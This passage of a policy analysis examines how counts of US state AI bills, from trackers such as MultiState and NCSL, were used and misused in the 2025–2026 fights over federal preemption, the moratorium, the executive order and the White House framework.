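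They didn't object to every bill. They praised proposals to study how government uses AI, Montana's "right to compute" law, and a Utah scheme that eases rules for companies that work with the state on safeguards. Most of the bills, they wrote, try to regulate AI before any harm has occurred, but they give no count to support this. They were most worried about two kinds:

- safety rules for frontier models, such as California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024;
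- laws against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment of people by automated systems, such as Colorado's SB 205.

Frazier and Thierer's main example of the burden was New York's RAISE Act, which at that stage would have required a yearly outside audit. If several states passed similar laws, an AI company might need different auditors in different states, each applying different standards. Courts could also interpret vague terms such as "reasonable care" differently. Large companies could absorb these costs more easily than startups. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told senators that week that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. Frazier and Thierer feared that differing state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China.

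The argument that state AI laws create a compliance problem depends on what the laws require and whether they conflict, so the number of bills does little to support it. Two incompatible laws might create a serious problem, whereas bills that only set up study committees would create none, even if a thousand of them passed.

Frazier and Thierer proposed two remedies. Congress could set a national standard that overrides state rules, with a few exceptions for matters such as local policing and education. If that proved too difficult, it could pause new state AI rules for a "learning period", much as it did in 1998 when it stopped states from imposing certain taxes on internet commerce.

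### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget package, because the Senate can pass such a package by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes. Senate rules keep unrelated measures out of budget packages, so the Republicans attached the moratorium to $500 million for AI systems at the Commerce Department. The House passed the package 215 to 214 on 22 May, IAPP reported.

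In its May newsletter, MultiState asked how many AI-related laws the moratorium would cancel, out of 99 from 2024 and 61 enacted by then in 2025, but it gave no number. In June, its *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* (2025) instead sorted state laws by how the House text would likely affect them.

| Likely effect | Examples of state laws |
|---|---|
| Almost certainly blocked | Broad laws such as Colorado's; chatbot disclosures; limits on AI in insurance reviews; bans on using AI to set rents |
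| Probably blocked | Disclaimers on political deepfakes; rules for autonomous vehicles; limits on facial recognition |
| Probably allowed | Funding and education programmes; general consumer protection laws; rules for state agencies' own use of AI |

Many of the bills in the headline count belong in the last row, so the moratorium would not have affected them. A week after the moratorium failed, the law firm Goodwin claimed in *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025) that the moratorium would have stopped "more than 1,000 AI regulatory bills". This claim overlooks the unaffected bills and also treats every AI-related bill as a regulation.

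It was hardest to tell whether the moratorium would block deepfake laws, which matters because they make up so much of the enacted total. In May, MultiState thought that many of them might survive because the House text dealt with AI systems and didn't mention the content they produce. By June it thought that the moratorium would probably block several kinds, including laws that make it a crime to commit fraud with a deepfake. That may overstate the moratorium's reach, because according to IAPP, the House had added an exemption for laws with criminal penalties, which MultiState's list of exemptions leaves out.

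Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed the moratorium, found at least 200 laws that it would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Because these laws were already enacted or in force, the figure is more relevant than a count of bills. But they ranged from deepfake bans to rules for autonomous vehicles, a mix much like that in MultiState's tracker. Opponents had reason to count broadly when describing what the public would lose and narrowly when describing the burden on companies.

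In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the measure as a condition on federal money for broadband. His first version put states' access to a $42 billion programme at risk. He then limited the penalty to $500 million in new funds and renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", though Democrats argued that the wording still threatened the full amount. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support for a five-year compromise because she feared it would cancel Tennessee's law against unauthorised digital copies of people's voices. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2025).

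### Adler's check of the 1,000 bills

During this fight Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, asked in an online post, *Has anyone done a breakdown of the various state-level AI bills*, what the 1,000 bills contained. He wanted to know how many were near-copies of one another, how hard they would be to comply with, and how many had passed. He then did the work himself. Adler (2025), in *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”*, estimated that

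- roughly 40% of the bills weren't really about AI;
- roughly 90% of the rest placed no specific requirements on AI developers;
- roughly 80% of state bills never become law.

By these estimates, 600 of 1,000 bills are about AI and 60 would bind developers. If those 60 pass as often as other bills, about 12 would become law. Adler thought that no more than about 40 proposals a year matter for frontier AI specifically, and that most of those would fail too.

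Adler's posted summary doesn't name the list of bills he checked or explain how he decided that a bill was really about AI, so the 40% may not apply to MultiState's count. His 90% also covers only requirements on developers, which leaves out the more common kind, since most of the private-sector mandates that MultiState found in the 2025 laws fall on deployers. His estimate of failures is conservative, since about 88% of the AI-related bills in MultiState's 2025 count didn't become law that year.

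Winters and Weiland published another reply in September, using Vanderbilt's data. They pointed out that states introduce nearly 250,000 bills a year on all subjects, so AI bills make up about 0.4% of them. They also disputed the idea that Democratic states dominate AI policy. States that Donald Trump won in 2024 had enacted 62% of the year's AI laws, while California ranked only 12th.

The 0.4% figure is weak evidence of the burden on companies, which could be heavy even if AI bills were rare. The ranking of states is also weak evidence because it gives every law equal weight. California enacted more of the 26 laws with private-sector mandates than any other state.

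### Whether one large state is enough

Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee on 18 September that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were "already pending". His only source was a May article he had co-written with Frazier. The figure was also out of date, since Vanderbilt had counted 219 bills signed into law by 11 August.

But his main argument no longer depended on the total. He said some states have far more influence on national markets than others, and pointed to almost 50 AI bills in California and more than 130 in New York. If one or two large states adopt strict rules, companies everywhere will have to meet them. A developer that offers the same model across the country may find it simplest to follow the strictest state's rules for all its customers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) added that these compliance costs would be hardest on startups.

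This is a good answer to Adler and to Winters and Weiland, because a single California law could affect more companies than dozens of laws elsewhere. But it fits poorly with the complaint about 50 different sets of rules, because a company that can satisfy every state by following the strictest one faces a single standard, though perhaps a bad one. It faces a patchwork only where the rules conflict or where it must repeat the same work for each state, as in the example of separate auditors. Adler had asked critics to identify the contradictions between state laws, and a count of bills doesn't do that.

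California's SB 53 is also an awkward example for Thierer's side because, according to MultiState (2025), the major developers mostly supported the law or stayed neutral on it.

### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025, House leaders tried again, planning to put preemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. MultiState released its analysis of the year's 136 laws that week. In its newsletter, it asked what federal officials wanted to preempt, and why, if so few of those laws placed mandates on companies. MultiState expected the new language to be narrower than the summer's moratorium and aimed at laws such as SB 53, to win over some Republican states.

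Republican governors still disagreed with their party's leaders in Congress. Ron DeSantis of Florida called a moratorium a "subsidy to Big Tech", and the governors of Utah and Arkansas also objected. Although he had signed SB 205, Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, had supported a moratorium in the summer to give Congress time to write a national law.

The attempt failed. A draft executive order had leaked on 20 November, and Trump signed the final version on 11 December, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). An executive order can't preempt state law without Congress, so this one tells the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold broadband money from the states that have them.

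At the signing, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that "over 1,000 bills" to regulate AI were going through state legislatures and that over 100 had passed. He also claimed that 25% of them were in California, New York and Illinois, Tech Policy Press reported. He named no tracker in the remarks it quoted. The totals are consistent with MultiState's November figures of 1,136 bills and 136 laws, but also with several other counts. By describing all the bills as attempts "to regulate AI", Sacks also left out the most important caveat, that most of the enacted laws place no mandate on private companies.

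In its 16 December newsletter, MultiState noted that people had "touted" its large bill total as a reason for preemption. It responded that few bills become law and that only a handful of the 2025 laws impose broad mandates. It also argued that states can correct their own mistakes, noting that Colorado had delayed SB 205 before it took effect and that the sponsor of SB 53 had worked with opponents of his bill that was vetoed the year before.

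MultiState wrote that a national standard would "of course" be preferable to states' separate experiments, but that Congress had no framework to put in their place. The firm has interests on both sides of this question, because some of its clients would benefit from a single set of rules and it sells help with the different rules of 50 states.

### The White House framework and 1,200 bills

The White House published its proposals for Congress on 20 March 2026. They include more than two dozen recommendations, on subjects including child safety, creators' rights and competitiveness, but no draft legislation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026). One recommendation was for Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens.

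Sacks defended the plan by saying that states had introduced 1,200 AI-related bills that year. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, traces the remark to a video clip posted on X on 24 March but doesn't name a tracker as the source of the number. It is very close to MultiState's count of 1,208 for 2025 and matches neither of the main counts from that week (MultiState's 1,561 and NCSL's roughly 800), so Sacks may have been quoting the previous year's figure.

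The exact total seems to matter little to the argument. The Free State Foundation, which criticizes state AI regulation, cited NCSL's much lower count in the same week and still found a "remarkable volume of regulatory interest".

In a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank concerned with marriage and family life, Jared Hayden tested the claim that states were heading in 50 directions on AI. He used data from MultiState and NCSL to compile 276 AI-related laws enacted from 2023 to 2025, excluding those on autonomous vehicles. Only 33 of them (12%), from 12 states, contained rules specifically for developers or deployers. The largest groups in Hayden's survey are listed below, and a law can appear in more than one.

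| Subject | Laws | States |
|---|---|---|
| Government use, committees and task forces | 85 | 34 |
| Deepfakes | 82 | 38 |
| Consumer protection | 69 | 28 |
| Education | 46 | 30 |
| Budget items | 43 | 28 |

Hayden's count of 33 is probably low. MultiState found 26 laws with private-sector mandates in 2025 alone, from 13 states, one more state than Hayden found in three years. He must have used a narrower test, but he doesn't say what it was. He also contrasts his result with a patchwork of 1,200 "laws", although Sacks was referring to bills, in a different year.

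Hayden concludes from the laws that consensus is growing among states, which share concerns about transparency, child safety and human control over important decisions. That counters the charge that states want entirely different things, but not the complaint about compliance, because states with the same aim can still write different rules. Hayden accepts that their definitions and wording vary.

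He favours a version of federal preemption that would let states keep stronger protections for children and consumers. He cites a draft bill by Senator Blackburn, who had helped to defeat the five-year moratorium.

### How writers who credit MultiState use its figures

Hayden credits MultiState by name, and his percentages for 2025 are correct, including the two that MultiState got wrong. He is less careful about who must comply with the laws. He says that the 26 laws with private-sector mandates "directly regulated AI companies", but most of them bind deployers. A deployer can be a health insurer that uses AI to review claims, which isn't an AI company in the ordinary sense.

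KPMG (2025), the accounting and consulting firm, told clients that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, crediting MultiState in a note. It discussed the bills most likely to affect those clients separately. It reported that nearly 20 states had introduced broad AI bills that year, but only Texas had enacted one, and Virginia's governor had vetoed another. These details give readers a better idea of the likely burden than the total alone.

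TechCrunch's article of March 2025, whose totals probably include bills in Congress, also credited MultiState.

Other writers cite a round number as background. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa open with "more than 1,000" bills in 2025 and say the volume "tells a story" about AI as a matter of governance. They add that most of the states' efforts dealt with concrete problems, such as how agencies should use AI and how to protect children.

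### Pressure on the states and deadlock in Congress

The executive order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the state laws it considered onerous. The department missed the deadline, as MultiState reported in a March 2026 newsletter. The threat to broadband funding still had some effect, and Virginia legislators held back on AI bills that session. In the same newsletter, MultiState described most of the hundreds of enacted state AI laws as "not very substantive", but said that legislators were paying more attention to the substantive parts of AI policy each session. It concluded that only Congress could fully stop the growth of state AI law.

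The White House also lobbied state legislators directly. In Tennessee, Senator Ken Yager spoke in favor of his bill to regulate frontier models and companion chatbots at a hearing on 24 March. Two weeks later he backed an amendment that removed the frontier model provisions, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. Opponents of an AI liability bill in Missouri warned that it could cost the state $900 million in broadband funding. Frontier model bills in Nebraska, Florida and Utah stalled or changed under similar pressure, while chatbot bills to protect children went ahead because the executive order exempts child safety.

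None of this lowers the number of bills introduced. Yager's bill counts as one bill with or without its rules for frontier models, so federal pressure could weaken bills while the total keeps rising.

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that by mid-June 2026 the White House had given no sign of suing a state over an AI law or withholding money from one. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said that states had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. The Illinois legislature had almost unanimously passed a safety bill that would require frontier developers to hire independent auditors to check whether they follow their own safety policies. That brought the first part of Frazier and Thierer's example closer to reality, although separate audits become a problem for companies only when other states add their own audit requirements.

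Congress had made less progress. In late March, Sacks predicted a bipartisan law within months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026). When a bipartisan draft appeared in the House in June, leading members of both parties attacked it.
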